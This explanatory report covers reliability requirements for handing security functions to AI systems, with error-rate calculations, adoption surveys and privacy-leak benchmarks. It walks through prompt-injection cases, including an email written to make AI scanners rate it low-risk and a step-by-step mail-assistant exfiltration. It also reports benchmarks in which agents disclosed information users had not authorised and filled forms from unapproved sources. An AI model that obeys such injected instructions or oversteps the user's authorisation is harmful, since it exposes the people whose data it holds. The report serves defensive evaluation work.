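# Reliability requirements for giving security functions to AI systems before their performance is established

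## What it means to give a security function to a learned system

A security function is a task whose failure lets an attacker in, lets information out or shuts out legitimate users. Examples include filtering email, approving logins, checking which commands a program may run and cutting infected machines off from a network. More and more organisations give such tasks to learned systems, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. Spam filters have learned from examples for more than twenty years. Large language models, the learned systems behind chatbots, have extended the use of learned systems to work that analysts used to do by reading and thinking, and organisations often switch them on before anyone has measured how frequently they make mistakes.

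Suppose a company asks its staff to report suspicious emails. Until recently, an analyst in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks, opened each reported message and decided what it was. The company now buys an AI agent to do this, such as Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, which starts work whenever a user reports a message. If the agent classifies the message as malicious, the incident stays open for an analyst. If it classifies the message as harmless, it labels the alert "False Positive" and resolves it. The agent records its reasons, and an analyst can read them and overturn the verdict, but the workflow does not wait for this review, and at this company nobody ever does it.

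Delegating a security function to a learned system means letting its decisions take effect without a person confirming them first. If a company uses an agent to classify messages as malicious or harmless, and people review only the ones it calls malicious, the company has delegated only the harmless verdict.

The agent's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags. Microsoft's "False Positive" label can be confusing because it describes the employee's report, not the agent's decision. When the agent applies that label wrongly, it has missed a harmful case.

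What these rates mean in practice depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are in fact harmful. In most organisations, according to Microsoft, more than 90% of reported emails turn out to be harmless. Take 1,000 reports a month with 100 attacks among them, a base rate of 10%, and assume for illustration a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The agent closes 5 of the 100 attacks and leaves 90 of the 900 harmless messages open. Analysts now read 185 messages instead of 1,000, which is the whole attraction. The closed pile holds 815 messages, 5 of them attacks. A manager who samples that pile will find that over 99% of the closures were right, and may well conclude that the agent almost never errs, when in fact one attack in twenty gets through. (An agent that closed every report unread would be right nine times out of ten.)

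Attackers also try to raise the miss rate. One method is prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material an AI system reads, to make it act against its user. The trade publication SC Media reported on a malicious email containing a ready-made assessment for AI scanners to copy. The text called the message a "standard invoice notification from a business partner" and rated the risk as low, while the attachment exploited a Windows flaw to run the attacker's code. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, write that almost all the prompt injections they see in real attacks are attempts to make AI security tools judge malicious content harmless. They work for Sublime, a company that inspects email, so they would see mostly attacks on email inspection. Still, attackers are clearly already writing text to deceive AI security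 tools.

### Advice, reversible action and irreversible action

How much harm an error does depends on what the system is allowed to do with its verdict. In the most limited arrangement, the system attaches an opinion to a reported email, and an analyst decides whether to close the alert. The company has formally delegated nothing, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it, can turn advice into delegation without anyone having decided on it. This has happened once an analyst agrees with the system several hundred times a day and no longer opens the emails.

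The system may instead act while a person keeps the power to undo the action, as when it closes an alert or blocks an internet address. How much this protects depends on whether someone notices an error in time. An analyst can reopen a wrongly closed alert a week later, but if an employee has meanwhile typed a password into the attacker's page, the attacker will still have it.

In the most extreme cases, the system takes actions that nobody can reverse, such as wiping a machine, letting a destructive command run, or sending a confidential file outside the company.

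Governments have begun to distinguish between these arrangements. In 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, issued *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*. The guidance tells organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and to require human approval for actions that have a high impact or change the state of a system. This distinction is hard to apply in our example, because closing an alert is narrow and reversible but also changes a state. A manager could cite the guidance both for and against letting the agent do it.

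### Judgement and access

A system has to read an email to judge it. Microsoft says its agent needs access to the content and metadata (sender, recipient, time and so on) of reported messages and to basic security data, as well as the right to manage alerts. Since nine in ten reported messages are harmless, the agent presumably reads mostly ordinary correspondence, some of it confidential. Other defensive tasks require more access. A system that hunts for intruders needs logs of who did what, and one that locks stolen accounts needs credentials that can lock any account.

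The company has to trust both the system's judgement and its use of the access it holds. Good performance on one is no evidence about the other. An agent could classify phishing very well and still leak the mail it reads. A prompt injection can attack both at once, because the text that corrupts the agent's verdict may also direct it to misuse its access.

Vendors find it easier to talk about how an agent is controlled than about how reliable it is. When Microsoft addresses whether its agent can be trusted, it cites internal reviews under its responsible-AI guidelines, minimum permissions, detailed logs and feedback that administrators can inspect. These are sensible controls, but most of them concern access and oversight, and none measures how often the agent wrongly closes an alert about a real attack. The product's performance page shows daily activity, average time to triage and computing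 capacity used, all of which could improve even if the miss rate doubled.

### What "established performance" would mean

A claim that a system's performance is established specifies an error rate, the population it was measured on, the attacker the system was tested against, and the version tested. A hypothetical claim might be that version 4.1 closed 2% of the malicious messages and left open 8% of the harmless ones, among messages that one company's staff reported between January and June, when the senders did not know what software would read their messages.

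Both error rates have to be included, because it is trivial to push one of them to zero. For example, a system that leaves every report open misses nothing, but it also saves nobody any work.

A test result applies only to the kind of cases the test was drawn from, called the test population. Microsoft's agent began as a phishing tool, and the company cites controlled evaluations in which it improved triage accuracy. Microsoft has since extended the agent, as a preview, to alerts about cloud servers and user accounts, such as signs of secret cryptocurrency mining or of someone trying common passwords across many accounts. However good the phishing evidence is, a buyer can learn almost nothing from it about how well the agent handles these other alerts.

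It is important to state which attacker a defence was tested against, because ordinary criminals who send the same message to a million people are much easier to stop than an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack to defeat it. A result against ordinary criminals is still useful, but it should not be taken as evidence that the defence would stop an adaptive attacker.

The version of the system is hard to specify. Microsoft says that the tools its agent draws on "continuously evolve", and each customer's analysts can teach the agent lessons that change its later verdicts on email. After a few months, two companies that bought the same product may be running systems that behave differently, so a test of one is only indirect evidence about the other.

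Few security teams could fill in even the first part of such a claim. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that the most common measure among practitioners was savings in time and cost, at 45%. Only 25% track recall, the share of real threats the system catches (one minus the miss rate), and 17% formally track the false-positive rate. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had misled them at least once in the past year, so a lack of errors does not explain the low figures. The Australian Signals Directorate advises buyers to test each tool in their own environment and keep monitoring it afterwards, rather than rely only on vendor claims, demonstrations or limited testing.

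### Why a written rule is easier to vouch for

Security teams have for years written rules such as "close any report of a message that comes from our payroll provider and carries a valid digital signature". A reviewer can read this rule and say exactly which messages it will close before it has closed any. If the software does something else, it has a bug, and the reviewer can prove it by pointing to the rule. Nobody has a comparable rule for recognising phishing, and if someone could write one, there would be no need to train a model. The only way to learn what the agent does with a class of messages is to test it on examples and count the outcomes.

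Reading a written rule shows what it will do but not how many attacks it will miss, so most written rules also lack established performance. Attackers evade them every day. But a rule's behavior is predictable, which makes its performance easier to establish.

When someone edits a rule, a reviewer can compare the old text with the new, but retraining a model can change its verdicts on messages that have no obvious connection to the new training data. Microsoft's agent has a milder form of this problem. When an analyst corrects a verdict in plain language, the agent stores a lesson based on the correction, which then influences its verdicts on similar emails. Microsoft lets the analyst preview the lesson, but the preview does not show how later verdicts will change, and Microsoft warns that feedback without detail can have unpredictable results.

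A miss rate of 1% on ordinary mail is measured on messages that nobody designed to exploit the system's weaknesses. An attacker with access to the same product can try different wordings until one gets through, then send that version to everyone. The miss rate for that message is close to 100%. Attackers probe written rules in the same way, but a defender can find the gap in a short rule by reading it. The defender of a learned system has to search for gaps by trial, much as the attacker does, and has less incentive to keep going.

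The agent's written explanations are of limited help here. An analyst can use one to see why a verdict looks wrong, but it comes after the decision and covers only that case.

### Adoption in late 2026

Most security teams now use AI in some form, but few say they let it act alone. Nearly all these figures come from surveys that security vendors ran or paid for, and the answers depend heavily on the question.

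In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) found that 79% of 444 practitioners used AI at all, though only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. The SANS Institute, a security training company, published that survey with sponsorship from vendors including Dataminr and Horizon3.ai. Bromiley's survey, also for SANS, put active use at 78%, up from 50% a year before. All 536 respondents came from organisations that were already adopting AI or planning to, which must raise the figure somewhat. Fourteen companies sponsored the survey, including Microsoft and Google (SANS Institute, 2026), and Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI to SOCs. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consultancy Accenture, reports that 77% of organisations had adopted AI for security, most commonly for phishing detection, at 52%.

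Surveys that ask narrower questions find lower shares. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) summarises Prophet Security's own survey of 250 people, which found 40% running AI in their SOC. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Dropzone AI, a competitor, found 39% using it in full production. The threat-intelligence company Flashpoint asked specifically about agents in a report published on 13 October. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) gives the results: 25% of teams actively use agents, 20% are running a pilot, 35% are considering them over the next one to two years and 20% have no plans to use them.

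The numbers are smallest for systems that act without approval. Darktrace, which sells AI defences, surveyed more than 1,500 security leaders for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) and found that 14% let AI act independently, including some remediation. Another 70% let it act once a person approves, and 13% use it only for recommendations. Only the 14% have delegated by the definition above. That figure may be too high, since 18% of chief information security officers reported such autonomy but only 9% of threat analysts, who are closer to the work, did. Bromiley found that only 7% of those using AI call their deployment fully autonomous.

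These surveys may also undercount delegation, because they ask about AI that acts, and people probably picture AI disconnecting a machine from the network or locking an account. Respondents could easily classify an agent that closes harmless-looking reports and passes the rest to an analyst as "human in the loop", although no human sees its decisions to close reports, which matter most.

Much of the pressure to delegate comes from the volume of alerts. User reports trigger a response in 77% of the SOCs that Crowley surveyed, in addition to alerts from other tools, and respondents named a lack of skilled staff as their biggest obstacle. Kelly reported that Dropzone's survey found that 55% of alerts are never investigated and that 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert. Dropzone sells a product to address this problem, so the figure deserves some caution. But if it is even roughly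 right, the alternative to using an unproven agent is often no investigation.

Attackers are also getting faster. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley describes an intrusion that began with a malicious software package and went from exploring the network to spreading across it within minutes. The attacker's scripts looked AI-written, though Bromiley says the team had no proof. SOCs set their alert thresholds and on-call rotas on the assumption that reconnaissance would stay as slow as it used to be. An analyst who has to wake up, log in and approve the response cannot do it in a few minutes.

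## Setting the requirement from the cost of errors

Before a security team delegates any function to an AI system, it needs to set a maximum miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay, and a minimum share of the time that the system must be working, all of which it can test. These limits depend on how much harm errors would do, which in turn depends on what the system does with its verdict, so the team starts by listing the actions the system would take.

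Lenny Zeltser, writing for SANS, sorts an agent's actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and sets the agent's autonomy separately for each. Zeltser weighs a mistake's "blast radius", or how much damage it can spread, against how fast someone can reverse it. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails may read every mailbox by itself, while a person approves each deletion. If the agent quarantines messages instead, an administrator can restore the wrong ones. The agent can then handle routine removals alone because its false alarms do much less damage, even though the model is no better than before.

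An invented company might draw up this list:

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Can someone undo it? | Reach of one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a second proof of identity at login | A minute of someone's time | A thief uses a stolen account | Yes, at once | One user |
| Quarantine an email | A late message | An employee may open an attack | Yes, if someone notices | Every mailbox that received it |
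| Delete an email | A lost message | Same as for quarantine | No | Every mailbox that received it |
| Cut a server off the network | Customers lose a service | Ransomware may spread | Yes, but not the lost hours | Everyone who uses the server |

Each row needs its own limits, because a false-alarm rate that nobody would notice at the login page could ruin the company if the system were disconnecting servers.

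### A limit on misses

Suppose the company expects 200 serious attempts a year to take over its accounts, and its directors will tolerate one success every five years, or one in 1,000 attempts. If every missed attempt succeeds, the miss rate can be at most 0.1%. If a separate control stops half of the missed attempts, the limit rises to 0.2%.

The directors should understand that the limit they agreed to, one successful attack in five years, is an average. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in any five years is 63%. If they meant to be 90% sure of having none, the miss rate can be no higher than about 0.01%, which is ten times stricter. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is no longer true once an attacker finds a method that works and repeats it. Showing that a system meets even the 0.1% limit takes thousands of test cases.

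### A limit on false alarms

Suppose a system examines a million events a day, ten of them hostile, with a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It catches nearly all of the hostile events but also raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

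precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Here *b* is 0.00001, so harmless events outnumber hostile ones by 100,000 to one, and the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms must fall to about ten a day, a rate near 0.001%. Eliminating misses would add only one real alarm every ten days.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how low an intrusion detector's false-alarm rate would need to be on a small network with a couple of dozen users. The network's computers wrote a million log records a day, and Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day that each left traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson compared this requirement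 with published test results, in which several detectors raised false alarms ten to a thousand times too often, though a few came close to the target.

The argument also depends on how people react to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. They suggested that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. This is the weakest part of the argument, though few people would expect an analyst to check the thousandth alert of the day as carefully as the first.

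Newer detectors have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of software that checks records of AI agents' actions for signs of hijacking. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The researchers then tested detectors themselves and calculated the results if only 2% of sessions were attacks. One detector ranked an attacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time, but at the 2% base rate it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

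Precision also depended on the type of harmless session. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% with ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% with "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. Whoever sets a false-alarm limit therefore has to specify the harmless cases it covers, such as a normal working week that includes backups and software updates.

### Blocking instead of alerting

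Axelsson's limit on false alarms is meant to keep the person reading them attentive. If the system blocks automatically, nobody has to stay alert, and the burden of false alarms falls on the people wrongly blocked. Whether 1,000 false alarms a day are tolerable then depends on how each one affects those people.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, the system should block whenever the probability that an event is hostile exceeds

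cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose an extra login check costs $5 in lost time and a missed hostile event costs $1,000 on average (most cause no loss, but a few are very expensive). The system should require the check whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.5%. The detector in the million-event example meets this threshold even though 99 of its 100 alarms are false, because each alarm has a 1% chance of being real. If blocking an event means taking down a server, which costs about as much as the attack would, the probability has to exceed 50%.

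The probability has to reflect the company's own base rate. A model trained on emails of which half were malicious may give a message a 90% chance of being malicious. If only one in 1,000 of the emails the model checks at the company is malicious, the correct probability for that message is about 0.9%. Elkan shows how to make this correction, provided that only the base rate has changed.

Microsoft sets a much stricter requirement for its automatic attack disruption, which isolates devices and disables accounts. It requires at least 99% precision, measured on production data, tries new detectors in an audit mode before broad release, and lets customers undo every action. In the million-event example, 99% precision would allow one false alarm every ten days. Microsoft makes the task easier by combining signals from email, devices and accounts into a single incident before acting. An incident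 with several suspicious signs is far more likely to be an attack than a single log record, so the base rate is higher. The 99% figure does not measure how many attacks the system misses.

A team can also require more than one sign of an attack. *SecODD* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that detects mass file renaming on a critical server, mistakes an approved migration for ransomware and cuts the server off. One proposed remedy is to require two independent indicators. If they really were independent and each had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, both would go off on only one harmless event in a million. But a migration that renames thousands of files probably also rewrites them, so indicators for renaming and for heavy disk activity could easily go off together. The team would have to check this against its own records of migrations and backups.

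Another possibility is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. However, waiting benefits an attacker who spreads within minutes.

Attackers may also cause false alarms on purpose. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, describes attackers who trigger automatic containment to lock out the organisation's users. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic does not account for these attacks, so the requirement also needs a hard cap on automatic containment, such as no more than five machines isolated in an hour without a person's approval.

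### Moving the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless cases. Only a better detector or better information reliably improves both rates, so the limits on misses and false alarms have to apply at the same threshold. If a vendor quotes its miss rate at one threshold and its false-alarm rate at another, a buyer can't get both rates at once.

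*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured this trade-off for models that read a task description and decide which of 15 permissions an AI agent needs. Granting an unneeded permission corresponds to a miss, because a hijacked agent could abuse it, and withholding a needed one corresponds to a false alarm. Noyan compared RoBERTa-large, a small language model fine-tuned for the job, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples. Excess risk in the table is the average severity of the unneeded permissions granted per task, where each permission counts for 3, 2 or 1 points.

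| Confidence required for high- / medium- / low-risk permissions | RoBERTa: excess risk | RoBERTa: tasks lacking a needed permission | Haiku: excess risk | Haiku: tasks lacking a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.42 | 27% | 0.67 | 22% |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 1.12 | 11% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.65 | 22% | 1.12 | 11% |
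| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.72 | 18% | 1.26 | 11% |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 2.88 | 10% |

The excess risk added per rescued task varies a lot between settings. With Haiku, the last step more than doubles the excess risk and rescues one task in 100. With RoBERTa, going from the strictest setting to the loosest rescues 11 tasks in 100 and adds 55 points of excess risk, or five points per rescued task. A company should make that change only if one more stalled task in 100 would harm it more than five points of excess risk. That depends on what work the company's agents do, which the table does not cover.

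Before the experiments, Noyan committed to letting a model enforce its decisions only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission and precision, averaged over the permissions, was at least 90%. No setting of either model met this standard. Noyan still calls the approach potentially deployable, which is fair for a version that only logs its decisions. Because Noyan set the standard in advance, readers can see how far the enforcing version falls short. The test used only 100 tasks, all legitimate, so it gives no evidence about task descriptions that an attacker has tampered with.

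### Accuracy and severity

In the million-event example, the detector is right 99.9% of the time, while software that never raises an alarm is right 99.999% of the time. A company that required 99.95% accuracy would therefore reject the detector and accept the software that never raises an alarm.

Accuracy is unsuitable as a requirement because it counts every error equally. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) uses the example of logins, where admitting an intruder can cost far more than turning away a legitimate user. In such cases, the decision that minimises cost often differs from the one that minimises errors.

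A plain miss rate has a milder form of the same defect. For example, 1,000 attacks a year might consist of 990 mass mailings that would cost $1,000 each and ten targeted frauds that would cost $500,000 each. A filter that stops every mass mailing and none of the frauds has a miss rate of 1%, but the frauds it misses account for 83% of the potential loss.

Severity weights correct for this if they are roughly right. At the setting Noyan recommends, permission to read the database made up 25% of RoBERTa's unneeded grants but 34% of the excess risk after weighting. However, a scale from 1 to 3 is probably too narrow, because a stolen customer database can easily cost a company a thousand times more than misuse of a minor permission. When losses vary that much, setting a separate limit on misses for the worst cases is safer than relying on a weighted average.

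### Delay and availability

A correct verdict counts as a miss if it arrives too late to prevent the harm. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) propose counting a deepfake scam as prevented only if the victim has not completed the harmful action. The verdict can therefore take no longer than the time the attacker needs to get the victim to complete that action, minus the time the response takes.

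Legitimate users also have to wait for the verdict. Noyan cites published figures of 0.6 to 1.0 seconds before Haiku starts to answer, and tens to several hundred milliseconds for models like RoBERTa, but did not time the two side by side. Users would hardly notice a one-second delay at the start of a task, but if the system checked each of 300 commands, Haiku would add three to five minutes.

Availability is the share of time that the system works at all. Cloudflare (2025), which carries and protects traffic for many websites, offers a learned model that scores each request for signs of automation. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the model's input file with duplicate entries. The file exceeded a size limit, the software that read it crashed, and much of Cloudflare's core traffic failed for about three hours. Customers on an older version saw no crash, but every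 request received a bot score of zero, so those who blocked bots turned away many real visitors. Testing the model for misses and false alarms would not have revealed this weakness.

A three-hour outage is within a 99.9% availability target, which allows almost nine hours a year. Whether that target is strict enough depends on what happens during the outage. If the system "fails open", letting everything through, 99.9% availability leaves about 0.1% of attempts unchecked. In the account-takeover example, that uses up the whole miss allowance, leaving none for the model's own errors, and attackers may deliberately strike during an outage. If the system "fails closed", blocking everything, an hour's outage in the million-event example blocks about 42,000 harmless events, as many as six weeks of false alarms. A hosted model may also refuse to analyse malicious code for a defender while running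 normally, and the availability figure should include such refusals.

### If the inputs are guesses

These calculations can look more precise than their inputs justify. Axelsson admitted that the probabilities in the original argument were subjective, and few companies know how many hostile events they face each day. But a rough input matters only if correcting it would change the decision, and a team can check this by redoing the calculation with each input ten times larger and ten times smaller.

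The estimate of 200 account attacks a year gives a miss limit of 0.1%. If the true number is 20, the limit is 1%, and if it is 2,000, the limit is 0.01%. A system that misses 5% of attacks fails in all three cases, so there is no point in arguing about the estimate. A system that misses 0.5% passes at 20 attacks and fails at 200, so the company has a good reason to count the attacks.

Suppose the million-event example had one or 100 hostile events a day instead of ten. Precision would be 0.1% or 9%, respectively, but analysts would still face at least 1,000 alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 170 hours a day, which is work for more than 20 analysts. The company should therefore not send analysts these alarms unfiltered, whichever base rate is right.

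An error in the false-alarm rate does change the decision. At 0.01% there would be about 110 alarms a day, enough work for two or three analysts. The rate is also the easiest input to measure, because a day of ordinary traffic supplies almost a million harmless events.

Costs are harder to estimate, although under Elkan's rule only their ratio matters. With the figures above, the extra login checks cost about $5,000 a day and prevent about $9,900 in losses. If a miss costs $100 instead of $1,000, the checks prevent only $990 in losses and aren't worth running, so the company needs a better estimate before it turns them on. Suppose instead that each alarm cuts off an employee's computer, which costs $500. The false alarms then cost $500,000 a day, and even if a miss costs $10,000, the system prevents only $99,000 in losses. The company can safely decide against automating this action even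 if its estimate of the cost of a miss is very poor.

Expected cost is a bad guide when one miss could destroy the company. A 1% chance of losing $100 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 million, but a small firm would survive only the second. Such a firm should set its miss limit directly, as the directors did when they set theirs at one successful attack in five years, and then look for the cheapest system that meets it.

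## Systems that hold sensitive information while making security decisions

An AI mail assistant that misjudges one malicious message can give away the whole mailbox, while a mail filter that makes the same mistake only lets that message through. This can happen when the assistant can read private data, reads material that outsiders can write, and can send data out. Most useful mail assistants meet all three conditions. If 1,000 messages a year contain hidden instructions and the system misses one in 1,000 of them, a filter lets through an average of one more bad message a year, but an assistant gives away an average of one mailbox. The company therefore has to set a far lower limit on misses for the assistant or remove one of the three conditions.

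### From one misjudgement to a leak

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of an employee who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. An attack on it would go like this:

1. The program that runs the assistant gives a language model the employee's request and a list of tools, such as "search mail" and "send mail".
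2. The model asks for a search. The program runs it and adds the emails it finds to the text the model is working from.
3. One of those emails comes from an outsider and contains an order to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The order now sits in the same text as the employee's request, and only the model's judgement keeps the two apart.
4. The model gets it wrong and asks the program to send the message.
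5. The program sends it.

Each time the model fills in a recipient, it decides by default whether the outsider may have the message. Nobody asked the assistant to make this decision, and the program has no code for it.

The company could stop this attack by keeping outsiders' mail out of the search, by giving the assistant a mailbox with nothing confidential in it, or by letting it write only to the manager. Blocking every route by which information could leave is difficult. Costa and colleagues point out that outsiders can observe the effects of some other tools, such as web searches. If a model opens a web address that contains a password, whoever runs the site receives the password.

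An outsider may be able to obtain sensitive information without planting an instruction. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that fill in web forms for a user. In one scenario, a customer wants to return a purchase and supplies the item, the date and the reason, but the shop's form also asks for something the customer left out. The agents tended to search for the answer in places the customer had not authorised, such as the order history in the logged-in account, and picked up other sensitive details there. The form's help text suggested that extra information would be useful, and the agents often supplied it. Across three agent frameworks and six models, the average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. Some of the information concerned other people, such as travelling companions. A prompt-injection detector would have had nothing to detect, because the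 form only told the agent to fill it in.

### How often models disclose what they should withhold

Whether a disclosure is proper depends on the setting. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of a patient who may expect a physician, but not a bank's loan officer, to see their medical data. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and terms of sharing. Changing any of these can turn a proper disclosure into a violation. A list of secret documents can't capture this, because a salesperson may disclose their lowest acceptable price to the sales director but not to the customer.

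In ConfAIde, an early test based on the theory, GPT-4 revealed private information in the wrong setting 39% of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). Newer tests give agents tools and work to do. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) contains 125 workplace scenarios in which an agent has to send someone a message. In each, simulated email, chat and calendar tools supply four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not see. The share of scenarios in which the agent disclosed at least one forbidden item ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, with GPT-5 at 27.8%.

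DeepSeek-R1's result is less impressive than it looks because the model passed on only 53% of the items that recipients needed, compared with 93% for GPT-5. Across the models, those that passed on more of the needed information also tended to disclose more that they should have withheld. A company that chooses an assistant by violation rate alone may therefore buy the least useful one, believing it to be the most discreet.

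The largest recent test covers current models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks across applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. None of the tasks asked for protected information. Instead, they created temptations, for example by asking for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents, which encourages an agent to put in too much. Some of the results:

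| Model and agent software | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

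Guo and colleagues first tried every candidate task on another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenClaw, and kept only those on which it leaked. The leak rates are therefore better for comparing agents than for predicting how often one will leak at a particular company. They still matter even if such tasks are rare. If an assistant sends 10,000 messages a year and one in 100 resembles a task from this test, even the best combination in the table would leak about 33 times a year.

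If each run of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking on every task, 86% of tasks would have leaked at least once in five runs. Only 46% did, so the leaks must be concentrated in certain tasks that leak repeatedly. This is fairly good news for a company that tests its own routine tasks before deployment, since it should find many of the bad ones in a few runs.

Agents were much better at protecting information that looks secret. Averaged over all 12 combinations, they leaked 17.1% of protected credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A conventional filter that searches outgoing mail for card numbers therefore protects the information that agents already leak least.

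Asking a model whether it understands the rules is a poor test of its discretion. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models disclosed sensitive information even though they had shown that they understood what they should not disclose. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents became more likely to disclose sensitive details after seeing other agents do so. An assistant that passes its tests when alone may therefore disclose more in a channel it shares with other agents.

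### A model as a trusted third party

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose giving models more secrets despite their poor discretion, in a setting that controls what they can output. Suppose two people want to know which of them is richer, but neither will tell the other how much they have. They could tell a third person whom both trust, or use a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the answer. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a capable model could take the third person's place. The two people would agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, the input format (say, 32-bit integers) and the only permitted outputs, "first" and "second".

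Cryptography is more efficient and safer than a model for comparing two numbers. A model is more useful when nobody can write the question as a precise calculation. For example, two research groups could find out whether their unpublished projects overlap without showing them to each other. A regulator could learn whether a company stores passwords unencrypted without seeing its code, and a landlord could learn whether a tenant had damaged the premises without watching the camera footage.

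The proposal assumes that the model keeps nothing from one use to the next, that the parties can verify which model and prompt ran and where the data could flow, and that the model is capable and trustworthy enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues say these conditions can only partly be met today. Before relying on such a system, people would need evidence that the model answers correctly even when one party writes its input to deceive it, as a research group could easily do by hiding an instruction in its list of projects.

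Someone would also have to limit repeated use. A single answer of "first" or "second" reveals very little, but a person who can repeat the comparison with invented fortunes can halve the range of possible values each time and learn the other's exact figure after 32 runs. A model that retains nothing between runs cannot detect this, so the surrounding system has to count the runs.

Shumailov and colleagues ran a small test in which Gemini 1.5 Flash had to check whether a graph was coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. Its accuracy was 35%, and it recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. The model is now long out of date. It did better when it wrote code to do the checking, which is a reason not to rely on a model's judgement where a short program would do.

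In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built what they describe as the first working trusted model environment. They ran small models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read. The seal does not stop the model from putting secrets in its answers. Without further defences, hostile queries extracted sensitive items word for word in 49% to 100% of outputs, depending on the model and task. They then trained the models to resist such queries and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if necessary. Leaks fell to at most 5% of outputs. The check took 8.6 seconds and a rewrite took another 29.4 seconds, compared with two or three seconds to produce the answer itself for one of the tasks.

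At a leak rate of 5%, an attacker who asks 20 questions can expect one leak on average. The true rate for paraphrased secrets could be higher, because Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check the answers and to count the remaining leaks. If it missed a subtle hint when checking, it would probably miss it when counting too. The system also received a list of the sensitive items in advance, so nobody tested whether it could work out for itself what to withhold from whom.

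### Keeping secrets out of the model's view

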